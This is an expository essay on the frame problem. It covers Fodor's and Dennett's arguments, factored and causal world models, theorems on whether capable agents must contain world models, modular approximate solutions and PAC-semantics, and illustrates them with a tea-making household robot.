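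Isotropy means that the agent can't safely exclude any belief in advance, and the Quinean property means that it has to take account of all its beliefs together. An encapsulated system can't meet either requirement, because it can't access some of those beliefs. For this reason, Fodor doubted that computation, as cognitive scientists understood it, could explain thought at all, although it worked well on small, separate problems. His "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science" holds that the more a mental process depends on everything the thinker believes, the less anybody understands it. Wheeler adds that knowing what to do is just as sensitive to context as knowing what to believe, so the difficulty extends to choosing actions.

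The encyclopedia describes three ways to resist the argument. The first is to deny that thinking draws so widely on a person's beliefs, but ordinary thought clearly does to some extent. The second is to deny that encapsulation prevents this, which is hard to maintain given what the word means. The third, and most promising, is to deny that modules must be encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, for instance, allows a module to use some outside information, as long as it can't use all of it.

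Even this looser kind of module will sometimes go wrong. If the robot's tea-making module has no access to the date, it will eventually pour sour milk into the tea. Fodor's argument implies that every limit on information carries some such risk, but it doesn't show how often the excluded information will matter or how much harm leaving it out will do. An agent that only has to be approximately right could accept a limit that caused rare and minor mistakes.

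### When to stop thinking

An agent that can consult all its beliefs also needs a way to decide when it has consulted enough of them. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In a passage from 1987 that Deise quotes, Fodor imagines an engineer who wants to build a rational machine. If the engineer limits the evidence the machine can consider, the limit will be arbitrary and the machine may miss something important. If there is no limit, the machine may never form a belief. Fodor asked for a non-arbitrary way to limit the search and admitted that he didn't have one.

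One practical answer is the *sleeping dog* strategy of STRIPS, which leaves a fact unchanged unless the action's description lists it as changing. If a robot stores a million facts and an action changes five, the program updates only those five. However, someone still has to specify which five, and the designer of a tea-making robot might well leave out the spoon because the robot's goal doesn't involve it. The strategy also assumes that most facts stay the same. Fodor disputed this assumption, arguing that whether it holds depends on the choice of state variables.

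Another answer appeals to *bounded rationality*, the idea, associated with the economist Herbert Simon, that a sensible agent takes account of its limited time and computing power. People miss consequences too. Beginners at chess overlook moves they could easily have found, and Dennett observes that people who carefully plan how to move a piano often get stuck halfway on an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suspects that people stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go. A robot that pulled the wagon a metre and then stopped to look at it might have noticed the bomb.

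Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, argue that nobody meets, or should want to meet, Fodor's standard of rationality. In their example, you are choosing a main course for your grandmother. You remember that she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, and complains that you always serve her kedgeree. So you make osso bucco. You have many other relevant memories, including her once saying that good veal was impossible to find, but you don't go through them all. You could also search libraries and question her friends. An agent that searched this thoroughly before forming each belief would form very few beliefs, and some of them would still be false.

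Deise argues more explicitly that Fodor must assume both that a rational agent takes account of all the relevant evidence and that people are at least sometimes rational in this sense. Deise thinks people never are, and proposes a weaker standard that they could meet. If we accept a weaker standard, modules and rules of thumb are no longer ruled out just for ignoring some evidence. Dietrich and Fields also trace the problem to Fodor's commitment to ideal rationality, which they consider incompatible with the view that the mind is a computer.

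Fodor's use of science as a model for individual thought also makes the task look harder. Carruthers points out in *On Fodor's Problem* (2003) that science is public and social, relies on books, records and diagrams, and changes its theories over months, years or centuries, while a person thinks privately, often without such aids, and has seconds or minutes to reach a conclusion. *So How Does the Mind Work* similarly objects that Fodor credits individual common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia. It took many people a long time to connect the age of the Sun with the origin of species, so a theory of individual thought doesn't need to explain how one person could do it quickly.

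Carruthers, who thinks that only a modular mind could reason quickly enough, also suggests how a limited search could replace an exhaustive one. Suppose somebody tells you that buffaloes are dangerous. Checking this against all your beliefs would take far too long. But if memory is organised by subject, you can look up what you believe about buffaloes and about harmless things, and see whether anything conflicts. This will catch the obvious contradictions in a small fraction of the time, though it will miss some indirect ones.

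Fodor objected that replies of this kind say only that an agent must limit its search, which everyone can accept, when the original question was where to put the limit. Pointing out that people make mistakes doesn't answer that question, because people don't ignore facts at random. Most would notice a bomb on a wagon. Wheeler adds that if an agent's shortcuts vary with the context, we still need to know how it chooses the right one. If they are the same in every context, there is no reason to expect them to exclude irrelevant facts and keep relevant ones. For example, a robot that considered only the ten facts it had stored most recently would always finish on time, but it would consider the bomb only if the bomb happened to be among those facts.

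### Fast search and useful search

Fodor's opponents and defenders are partly answering different questions. One is how an agent can avoid examining everything it knows. The philosopher Richard Samuels has a good answer, summarised in the encyclopedia's article on modularity. He points out that a system can have access to all of its information without using all of it, so isotropy doesn't make thought impossibly slow. For example, according to the article on the frame problem, a search engine asked for "banana" and "mandolin" finds every page that mentions both, among several billion, in a fraction of a second. The engine needs an index, but it doesn't need to be cut off from any of its data.

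A good index doesn't explain why an agent looks up the right things. The user supplied the words "bananas" and "mandolins", so the search engine didn't have to work out that they were worth searching for together. R1 could have had an excellent index and still failed to look up the bomb.

This second question also has a harder and an easier form. The harder form is how an agent could be sure it had missed nothing relevant. Probably no agent can be sure of this outside very restricted problems, and people evidently manage without such certainty. The easier form is how an agent finds enough of what matters, often enough, to get by. People do this, so it needs an explanation, and a designer would want a household robot to do it too.

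Sperber and Wilson offer part of an explanation. They define a piece of information as more relevant the more it changes or supports an agent's beliefs, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Suppose a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. The news that you have won $500 is more relevant than the news that you have won one of the three prizes, because you learn more from it for no extra effort. The same news would be less relevant if it came as a logical puzzle about the square root of 2,207, because you would have to solve the puzzle first.

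An agent can't calculate these quantities for everything it might think about, since that would bring back R2D1's problem. Sperber and Wilson suggest that it starts with whatever is easiest to notice and bring to mind. Several lines of thought compete for its attention. The agent puts more effort into a line whose results are increasing and, after a short grace period, less into one whose results are declining. This is their answer to Hamlet's problem, and they accept that it will sometimes make the agent drop a promising idea too soon.

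The proposal avoids Wheeler's dilemma because the rule of starting with what is easiest is the same in every context, while what is easiest changes with the context. For example, seeing a snake brings to mind beliefs about snakes, not beliefs about the frame problem. The rule can be simple because the agent's attention and memory are already organised around what tends to matter. The rule would have saved R1 only if thinking about the wagon had readily brought to mind the things on top of it.

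Sperber and Wilson had no theory of how memory becomes organised in this way. Chiappe and Kukla objected that one could explain any success in hindsight by supposing that the right facts had been stored together. Sperber and Wilson replied that psychologists could test such claims independently, for instance by checking whether thinking of one fact makes people quicker to recall another. That makes the account testable, but an engineer would still have to find out which facts to store together.

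In a small enough world, the designer can work out by hand which consequences are relevant. The designer of a chess program, for example, knows every kind of fact that could matter in a game. Wheeler, drawing on several critics of AI, says that most AI researchers had avoided the frame problem by working with fairly static, closed worlds with only a few contexts. McCarthy called the weakness of programs built this way "brittleness". They worked because somebody had carefully debugged their facts, and a program that had drawn only true conclusions could start drawing false ones after its designer added another true fact.

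Wheeler distinguishes acting flexibly within a context from adapting to new contexts when nobody can say in advance how many there will be. A designer who knows about cups and spoons can tell a robot to check for spoons. But the robot may later have to deal with a phone propped against the cup, a wasp inside it, or a note left under it for someone to find. Sperber and Wilson attribute people's ability to cope with such things to both evolution and learning. Evolution may explain why people notice sudden noises and moving objects, but they must have learned to check a teacup for spoons from experience with teacups.

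## Does learning from experience remove the problem?

A robot that learns doesn't need hand-written rules about cups and spoons. It can build a world model by lifting cups and recording what happens, but the model still has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes. That is far too much to learn unless the world has some structure that the robot can exploit.

A kitchen described by 20 yes-or-no variables, such as whether the cup is in the cupboard and whether the kettle is on, has 2^20 possible states, or about a million. Actions can have uncertain results, so a full table for one action needs a probability for every pair of a present state and a next state. That is 2^20 × 2^20 = 2^40 numbers, or about a trillion. The robot would also have to try the action in every state, because the row for one state contains no information about any other. After learning to lift a cup with the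 kettle off, it would have to learn again with the kettle on.

The robot needs far fewer probabilities if each variable's next value depends on at most three variables in the present state. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations of values, so the robot needs eight probabilities for each variable, or 20 × 8 = 160 in total. These are also much easier to learn. If the eight combinations are equally common, 800 attempts provide about 100 examples of each. To find the probability of a whole next state, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the 20 variables' next values, which is correct only if the variables change independently given the present state.

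### One small table for each variable

This is a *factored transition model*, usually written as a *dynamic Bayesian network*. The network has two nodes for each variable, one for its value before the action and one for its value afterwards. An arrow from one node to another means the first value affects the probability of the second, and each "after" node has its own small table of probabilities. In the 1990s, several researchers worked out how to describe actions this way. Davidson and Fehling remark in *A Structured, Probabilistic Representation of Action* that the most important information in such a network lies in the missing arrows.

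The frame problem reappears here in a new notation, as Boutilier and Goldszmidt showed in *The Frame Problem and Bayesian Network Action Representations* (1996). In their example, a robot drops an object. Whether the object is broken afterwards depends on whether it was already broken, whether the robot was holding it and whether it is fragile, so the table has eight rows. Only two rows cover the effect of the drop, where a fragile object in the robot's hand ends up broken. In the other six, the object stays as it was. Every variable that dropping never affects also needs an arrow from its old value to its new one, and a table in which its value persists. These rows and arrows serve as frame axioms. Boutilier and Goldszmidt propose having software fill them in and giving each variable an "else" branch that covers every action not mentioned. The result is about as compact as a set of successor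 state axioms.

Probabilities can also allow for surprises that those axioms rule out. In Poole's *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, a robot is still carrying a key after an action if it was carrying the key before, the action wasn't picking up or putting down the key, and the robot didn't drop it. The condition that the robot didn't drop the key can have a probability. A similar condition could give every vase a small chance of breaking during any action. The robot would no longer be certain that the vase was intact, but it still wouldn't know that it should watch the cat.

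The independence assumption fails when one object carries another. Suppose the robot tries to lift a cup with a spoon in it, and its grip fails one time in ten. The cup moves with probability 0.9, and so does the spoon. A model that treats the two movements as independent predicts an 18% chance that one object will move without the other, which never happens. Adding an arrow from the cup's new position to the spoon's new position fixes this. Boutilier and Goldszmidt use such an arrow for a briefcase and its contents, and it works whether someone carries, drops or throws the briefcase.

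Arrows of this kind can also limit how much the robot has to recalculate. Davidson and Fehling imagine a robot that has to fetch an object secretly from an office building. If it drops the object, the noise may trigger a sound sensor, which may set off an alarm, which may bring a guard. Their algorithm starts from the direct effects of the action and follows the arrows forward, updating only the variables it reaches. In this example, it predicts that a guard may come but does not recalculate the object's weight. However, an expert has to specify the direct effects. Davidson and Fehling point out that even a complete transition table for an action would not be enough to identify them.

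### Variables that matter only sometimes

An ordinary network has an arrow wherever one variable *ever* affects another. But the cup's movement affects the spoon only if the spoon is in the cup. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave a formal account of such cases. Two variables X and Y have *context-specific independence* if Y makes no difference to X once certain other variables C have particular values c:

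P(X | Y, C = c) = P(X | C = c)

A decision tree can represent this more economically than a table. For the action of lifting the cup, the tree for the spoon's position might be:

```
Is the spoon in the cup?
├── No:  the spoon stays where it was
└── Yes: Does the cup move?
         ├── No:  the spoon stays where it was
         └── Yes: the spoon goes where the cup goes
```

The second question appears on only one branch of the tree, and the teapot does not appear at all. A robot that had learned this tree would check for a spoon and ignore the teapot, which is what its designer wanted. It wouldn't have to consider the teapot and label it irrelevant each time, as R2D1 did. So an agent could learn at least some of what is relevant in advance.

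The difficulty is finding the right tree. If a robot keeps track of 1,000 variables, there are about 166 million sets of three that might determine where the spoon goes. The robot could avoid testing them all by adding one variable at a time and keeping whichever most improved its predictions, but this works only if the relevant cases turn up often enough. If the cup has a spoon in it once in every 500 lifts, a model that always predicts that the spoon will stay put is right 99.8% of the time. Training that rewards average accuracy therefore does little to make the robot learn the exception, even if the exception is what ruins the tea. Some conditions with short logical formulas also require exponentially larger trees, as Boutilier and Goldszmidt note.

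### Fridgeons and grue

The calculation that gave 160 numbers started from 20 sensible variables, and with a different choice the saving can vanish. Fodor made the same complaint about the law of inertia, using an invented property described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A particle is a *fridgeon* at a given moment if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that moment. When Fodor switches off his fridge, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so one small action changes an astronomical number of properties. One short formula can describe this change, so fridgeons cause no trouble for the narrow frame problem. But Fodor wanted to know what principle excludes them from the list of variables.

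The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about learning. An object is *grue* if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", even though the first implies that emeralds will be blue after t.

A learning agent faces the same choice in how it encodes what it perceives. When a robot turns its camera, nearly every pixel changes, even though nothing in the kitchen has moved. If the robot records where objects are relative to itself, turning still changes all of those positions. If it records positions relative to the room, turning changes only its own direction. These last two codes can contain the same information, but only the room-relative one allows small tables.

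Good performance doesn't guarantee that an agent encodes the world well. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, any two agents whose performance approaches the best possible must draw the same distinctions wherever these affect their decisions. But the agents can encode those distinctions differently, as long as the translation between their encodings is invertible, meaning it loses no information. So the theorem doesn't rule out an agent whose internal variables resemble fridgeons.

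An agent could try several codes and keep whichever gave the simplest accurate predictions. That would probably eliminate fridgeons, because tracking them takes effort and adds nothing to what the robot already knows about the fridge. It wouldn't reliably eliminate errors like grue. If a robot has trained only in a kitchen where every cup is white, "cups hold tea" and "white things of this shape hold tea" have made identical predictions. The robot can't tell which is right until it tries a cup of another color, such as blue, so more practice in the same kitchen won't help.

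### Why good predictions may not be enough

Some philosophers thought the frame problem was just the problem of induction, which is how to justify conclusions about the future from past experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Fetzer argued in 1991 that both problems concern why we should draw some inferences about the future and not others, so the frame problem is a special case of the problem of induction. Hayes disputed this. If Fetzer was right, a sufficiently good learner would have no separate frame problem to solve.

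Dennett had already argued against this view. He said that R1D1 could know every probability and still not find the one that mattered in time. Its belief that the bomb will stay on the wagon (probability 0.997) would be mixed in with others, such as the belief that no live elephants will be in the room (0.999996). Solving induction would therefore not be enough for R1D1 to save the battery.

But this argument assumes that R1D1 has no order in which to search its beliefs, and a factored model provides one. R1D1 could start from its goal, the battery's survival, and trace the model's dependencies backwards. The battery's survival depends on whether the bomb is nearby when it explodes. If the bomb is on the wagon, its position depends on the wagon's position. R1D1 would reach the bomb in two or three steps without ever considering the colour of the walls.

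Searching backwards works best for short plans. If every variable depends on three others, tracing an outcome back through one action involves up to three variables, through two actions up to nine, and through seven actions up to 2,187. At seven actions, a robot with 1,000 variables might have to consider all of them, although in practice many of the paths would overlap and context would rule out others. So learning the structure of the world as well as its probabilities answers part of Dennett's argument, but the remaining problem gets harder as the agent looks further ahead. Dennett thought that programs built on scripts would stay insect-like until they could learn from their errors without a designer's help.

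### Networks that store no list of facts

A trained neural network stores its knowledge as numerical weights on the connections between simple units, so it has no list to search. A standard network performs the same number of operations for every input, so it always stops after a fixed amount of computation and can't get stuck proving irrelevant facts about walls. This solves Hamlet's problem for a single prediction, but the prediction may still leave out something relevant, such as the bomb.

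*Connectionism* is the view that networks of this sort can explain thought, and some of its supporters claimed that they would easily handle the frame problem. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, disagreed. They considered *intrinsic* representations, in which the right consequences follow from the structure of the representation itself. A scale model of R1's room is an example, because pulling the model wagon also moves the model bomb. Spreading each piece of information over many units, as a network does, might seem a promising way to get the same benefit, but Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that networks could encode large amounts of complexly structured information. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for connectionism than for classical cognitive science.

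Their doubt about scale was reasonable in 1998 but is weaker now, because large language models encode far more structured information than any network of that time could. Size does not remove every difficulty, though. Billing (2011), in *Achilles’ heel of cognitive science*, concludes that many connectionist models still face, to some extent, both the frame problem and the problem of having to assume in advance what kinds of things the world contains.

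Networks also have a counterpart to frame axioms, since a network that predicts the whole next state has to learn to copy whatever doesn't change. If it copies each of 1,000 unchanged variables correctly 99.9% of the time, it makes one mistake per step on average, and the mistakes build up over a long plan. A designer can instead train the network to predict only the changes and keep everything else the same by default, which is the sleeping dog strategy with a learned list of effects. Its typical mistake is again to miss an indirect effect, such as the spoon being carried along.

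### Must a capable agent have a world model?

An agent might avoid these difficulties by not predicting at all. Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at the kitchen instead of representing it. Such an agent has a policy that maps observations directly to actions. But the policy may need to contain an implicit world model to be generally competent.

People now use the term "world model" rather loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), they apply it to predictive models, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it narrowly, to mean a good approximation to the environment's transition probabilities. They prove that any agent competent enough at a wide enough range of multi-step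 goals must have learned such a model, whatever the agent's design.

Their proof extracts the model by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how likely the robot thinks it is that its grip will hold when it lifts a cup. We set it the goal of lifting the cup 100 times, and it succeeds in either of two ways:

- It first turns left, and then at most k of the lifts work.
- It first turns right, and then more than k of the lifts work.

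The robot can't control how many lifts work, so it does best by choosing the more likely side. If its grip holds 70% of the time, a competent robot turns right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. We can infer the probability from the value of k at which it switches, somewhere near 70. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model from the robot's choices alone.

Let P be a true transition probability, n the greatest number of sub-goals in a goal that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

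√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a grip that holds 70% of the time, a robot with n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1 must have the probability right to within about 0.02. But if the cup's handle has a 1-in-500 chance of coming off, the permitted error for that probability is about 0.0021. This is slightly more than the probability itself, so the robot could treat the accident as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no model.

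A spoon in the cup is a different kind of rare case, because the spoon is seldom there but is almost certain to move with the cup when it is. The theorem implies that the robot knows this, but only because it assumes that the robot also does well at goals that test it. Nayebi's version assumes good performance only on average, and it guarantees accuracy only on average. An agent with an average error of 0.01 over 10,000 transitions could be completely wrong about 100 of them. Nayebi also observes that nothing can force an agent to draw distinctions that its goals never test.

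Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action led to only a few possible next states. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the test world was much simpler than a kitchen, since just five yes-or-no variables can produce more than 20 states.

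These results undermine the idea that a policy could be general and yet contain no information about how the world works. They don't solve the broad frame problem, because they assume an agent that already acts well. They also don't show how the agent uses its information, or whether it plans with its model. They leave out time pressure, which is central to Dennett's story. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, but warns that the theorem might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly. The goals in this extension concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has.

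### When the context changes

A model that is accurate in one kitchen may fail in another. If a cup and spoon always move together, an agent can't tell from the transition probabilities whether the cup carries the spoon or the spoon carries the cup. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing the direction of causation between two variables that change at the same time. But if somebody ties the spoon to the shelf, the agent needs to know the direction to predict whether the cup will still move.

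In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of such changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, one that represents what affects what. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. The theorem shows that an agent without this knowledge will do badly after some of the changes, but not that training will produce the knowledge.

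In that theorem the agent knows which change has taken place, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen often has to work it out. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must infer the context from their own experience. Suppose two kitchens look identical, but the cupboard doors in one stick and need a hard pull, while in the other a hard pull breaks the hinges. If a robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must differ between the two by the time it reaches the cupboard, for instance because it has recorded how earlier doors behaved.

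Yamin and colleagues calculate how different the robot's memories must be. Let ε be the amount by which its expected total reward falls short of the best possible, g the cost of choosing the wrong pull, and ρ the probability that it reaches the cupboard. If it arrives early enough that we can ignore any discount for later rewards, then

difference between memories ≥ 1 − 2ε / (ρg)

The difference is 0 if the robot's memories have the same probabilities in both kitchens, and 1 if no memory could occur in both. If the robot always reaches the cupboard and loses 10 points for a wrong pull, it can fall short by at most 1 point only if the difference is at least 0.8.

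The robot needn't remember everything about each kitchen, however. Yamin and colleagues' result applies only when no single action is good enough in both contexts. If a moderate pull opens the sticking doors and doesn't damage the weak hinges, the robot can treat the two kitchens as one.

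## What would a modular, approximate solution consist of?

A robot that opens every cupboard with the same moderate pull doesn't have an accurate model of any particular hinge. It is roughly right across a limited range of kitchens, which is enough to get the doors open. The modular proposal is that an agent could manage most of what it does in this way. As an argument, it runs:

1. Within any one context, only a few state variables affect what an action does or whether its effects matter.
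2. An agent can learn how those few variables behave, accurately enough for its purposes.
3. The agent can usually tell which context it is in.
4. When the agent gets something wrong, the error stays small and doesn't spread to other contexts.
5. So the broad frame problem is manageable in practice, even if it has no general solution.

A modular, approximate solution would provide only *containment*, which means keeping errors small within each context and stopping them from spreading beyond it. The agent would still miss some consequences that matter.

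Premise 1 already has some support, since a factored model of a kitchen works only if each variable depends on a few others. The premise is also compatible with Fodor's claim that any belief could turn out to be relevant, because a belief that could matter may rarely do so. For example, the date can matter to making tea, but it makes no difference on nearly every occasion.

The other premises are less secure. Experiments with agents that learn separate skills and models bear on premise 2. Premise 3 requires a good *selector*, whatever determines which module is in charge, and Dreyfus's regress gives reason to doubt that one is available. Premise 4 is probably the most open to doubt, because spoons, cups and tablecloths affect one another even if separate modules handle them. Large general-purpose models raise a different doubt, since they might make the frame problem manageable without any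 modules.

Small weaknesses in separate premises also combine. If a robot picks the right module 95% of the time, and the right module succeeds 98% of the time, the robot succeeds about 93% of the time, or more often if a wrong module sometimes works. The argument also assumes that contexts recur. If every morning in the kitchen were a new context, the robot would never have enough experience of any one context to learn about it.

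### The parts of a module

To say whether a module is doing its job, we need to specify four things:

- its *contexts*, the situations in which it should be in charge;
- its *footprint*, the state variables that it reads or changes;
- its *local model or policy*, which predicts those variables or picks actions on the basis of them;
- its *tolerated error*, the proportion of occasions on which it may go wrong.

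If ε is the tolerated error, the module is adequate when

P(the outcome is acceptable | the situation is one of the module's contexts) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose the household robot has a module for fetching cups to make tea. Its contexts are situations in which the cup is upright on an open shelf, the light is good, and nobody else is reaching for the cup. Its footprint is 12 of the robot's 1,000 variables, including the positions of the cup and the gripper, whether the handle is wet, and whether the cup is empty. Its local model includes the decision tree for spoons, and its policy is to grip the handle and keep the cup level. Its tolerated error is one bungled lift in 100.

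The robot now reaches for a cup with a spoon in it. The module checks for contents on every lift, so it detects the spoon and predicts that the spoon will move with the cup. If the robot were cleaning the cupboard instead, another module would lift the cup in much the same way, but its footprint would include the patch of shelf underneath, which it would wipe next. Neither module has to work out during the lift which consequences are relevant. However, something has to determine whether the robot is making tea or cleaning.

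Suppose somebody has propped a phone against the cup. When the robot lifts the cup, the phone slides off the shelf and breaks. All 12 variables in the footprint have the values the module predicted, so the lift was a success by the module's own measure. This is why the definition refers to an acceptable outcome and not just to correct predictions. In separation logic, a proof establishes that a program stays within its footprint, but a learned module's footprint is only a guess that nothing outside it will matter.

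The robot could add a variable for whether anything is leaning on the cup, but each extra variable makes the module slower to learn. The right size for a footprint depends partly on how serious the mistakes are, so a robot that handles antique china should probably check more variables than one that handles plastic mugs.

### Frames, scripts and layered robots

Minsky's frames and Schank's scripts were modules of roughly this kind, but people wrote them by hand. A script for eating in a restaurant covered one type of situation, had slots for a few variables such as the waiter and the bill, and supplied the usual sequence of events. According to Dennett, the idea behind both was that life's experiences are variations on a manageable number of themes. A program with a good stock of themes would be especially sensitive to departures from the expected pattern.

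Dennett again objected that such programs coped only with what their designers had foreseen. A designer who added a provision for a case that had gone wrong was betting that similar cases would come up again. Dennett conceded that people also rely on stereotypes, but said that they form their own and can fall back on a deeper understanding when a stereotype fails. In 1984, nobody had a workable account of how experience could guide the formation of new scripts.

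Brooks divided his robots' control systems by behaviour instead of by type of situation. In the design he published in 1986, each layer connected the sensors to the motors by a short route. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards places it could see in the distance. A higher layer could override a lower one, but if the higher layer broke down, the robot still avoided obstacles. No layer maintained a full description of the room, so none had to update one.

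Dreyfus replied that such robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. They respond only to fixed features, so they never have to determine which features are relevant. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that the robots solved the problem, but the modular proposal is meant to finesse it as often as possible. Its defenders need to show that this still works when the robot has thousands of possible features to respond to and its tasks keep changing.

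By the 1990s, many researchers had settled for something similar. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn reported that researchers discussing the frame problem often concluded that only piecemeal solutions were possible, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, in special circumstances. Some added that a full solution was unnecessary because people don't have one either. If they are right, a partial solution is a reasonable goal, but it is still unclear which heuristics a machine would need and where it would get them.

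Learning answers part of Dennett's objection. A robot that has broken a phone can adjust its own module without waiting for a designer, so its stereotypes come from its own experience. But a learned module still depends on the future resembling the past, and learning doesn't prevent the first broken phone. It also doesn't provide the deeper understanding that Dennett thought people could fall back on, unless the agent has a more general model to consult when its modules fail.

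Dreyfus's objection still applies in a narrower form. The features a module responds to are no longer fixed, because training can change them. But training usually takes many examples, and what is relevant can change in a second, as when a child runs into the kitchen. The robot then has to switch to a module it already has, and learning helps only if it has trained the selector as well as the modules.

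### Does quick thinking require modules?

Carruthers's view that only a modular mind could think quickly enough rests on an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises roughly as follows:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Its computations must be *tractable*, meaning that they can finish with the time, energy and other resources a person has.
3. Only encapsulated systems can compute tractably.
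4. So the mind consists entirely of encapsulated systems.
5. So the mind is probably modular throughout.

The case for step 3 is that a system that might consult any piece of information needs an instruction for what to do with each one. *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva* (Carruthers, 2008) cites Christopher Cherniak's calculation of what exhaustive checking would involve. A truth table that tests 138 beliefs for consistency needs a line for every combination of true and false, which makes 2^138 lines. Even a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in 20 billion years.

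The argument's conclusion depends on whether "encapsulated" has Fodor's strict sense, which Carruthers calls *narrow*, or Carruthers's own looser sense, which he calls *wide*. A narrowly encapsulated tea module would have only its own variables and tables. A widely encapsulated one might also look up the milk's use-by date, but it could not search all of the robot's memory. The argument requires only the wide sense, though Fodor would not have counted a widely encapsulated system as encapsulated.

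Two further distinctions make the idea more useful for an agent that learns. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers separates limits on what a module accepts as input from limits on what it consults while processing that input. A module could accept a request about any object in the house and still consult only a small store of facts about lifting things. He thinks the second limit is what keeps computation tractable. His later essay adds that the store's contents need not be fixed. A person's language system can learn a new irregular verb and still use only its own store at any given moment. Carruthers finds the same arrangement in SOAR, a general problem-solving program by Allen Newell. SOAR attaches a "frame" of information to each goal and can use only that frame while it pursues the goal, but the frame's contents can change over time.

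Step 3 is the weak point. Samuels pointed out that a system can have access to everything without using everything, as a search engine does. Encapsulation isn't enough for speed either. A module with only 138 beliefs is tightly encapsulated, but it would never finish if it checked them with a truth table. Speed comes from the search method, and a small store of beliefs only makes some bad methods fast enough to use.

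Carruthers came to accept much of this. Psychologists who study *simple heuristics* have found quick rules that do surprisingly well. For instance, a person asked which of two German cities is larger can choose the one they have heard of, if they have heard of only one. A rule like this could stop a search early even if the search had access to all of memory. Carruthers concluded that the heuristics programme undermines one of the main arguments for a wholly modular mind, at least as philosophers usually understand modules, and that the notion of a module needed rethinking.

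A fast search still needs a good query, though, and modules might be more useful for supplying one than for saving time. The cup-fetching module contains a short list of questions that have usually been worth asking in its contexts, such as whether there is anything in the cup. *How to Stop Thinking* (Stephens, 2008), a thesis that defends Carruthers's approach, quotes Fodor's own explanation of why a module has no trouble with relevance: "only what's in its database can be in the frame". The same list would be useful to an agent whose memory was completely open. The agent could ask the usual questions first and look further if the answers were odd or the stakes were high.

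The proposal needs some limit on what passes between modules, though not strict separation. Without a limit, every module would again have to deal with everything, and Stephens worries that wide encapsulation might lose the benefit of modularity in this way. He finds a possible answer in the linguist Ray Jackendoff's work on speech. In the McGurk effect, vision affects hearing, so people who see a mouth saying "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba" hear "da". In Jackendoff's account, though, the speech system receives only the few features of a sound that are visible on the face, not everything the person can see. A robot's camera module could likewise send its lifting module the information that something is touching the cup, without sending the whole image.

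Carruthers also takes an argument for modules from Herbert Simon that doesn't depend on speed. Simon imagined two watchmakers. One assembles each watch piece by piece and may have to start again after an interruption. The other makes small units first and then joins them, so an interruption undoes much less work. Carruthers expects evolution to favour minds built in the second way, since damage to one part would leave the others working. Critics reply that living things aren't always so divisible. An animal's number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes that make its body symmetrical, so evolution can't easily change one without the other.

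A robot's designer can choose whether to make it modular. If spoon-handling is in a separate module, the designer can retrain it without disturbing how the robot opens doors. This advantage holds even if the human mind turns out not to be modular, which is quite possible. According to the encyclopedia, the general arguments for a wholly modular mind are unconvincing and direct evidence for it is scarce.

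### What can "roughly right" guarantee?

A frame axiom such as "lifting a cup doesn't move anything else" is false when the cup has a spoon in it, but it is true of most lifts. In classical logic, a single counterexample refutes it. Leslie Valiant proposed a weaker standard called *PAC-semantics* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). A rule is (1 − ε)-valid if it holds with probability at least 1 − ε in cases drawn from some fixed distribution, such as the lifts that the robot ordinarily makes. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, mentions frame axioms as an example of rules that are not strictly true in the real world but are still useful approximations.

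Ordinary deduction still works under this standard, but the errors of the premises add up. Suppose the robot relies on three rules:

- Lifting a cup doesn't move anything else (99.8% valid).
- The grip holds (99% valid).
- When the kettle's light is on, there is water in the kettle (98% valid).

The errors are 0.2%, 1% and 2%, so any conclusion that follows from all three rules is at least 96.8% valid. The robot also doesn't have to write down the learned rules. In Juba's illustration, we know that the birds in an aviary fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time we see most of the birds don't eat fish. We can infer that most of them fly, although we haven't seen any fly and have no exact rule about which birds eat fish. His algorithm answers such questions directly from incomplete examples, as long as a sufficiently simple proof exists.

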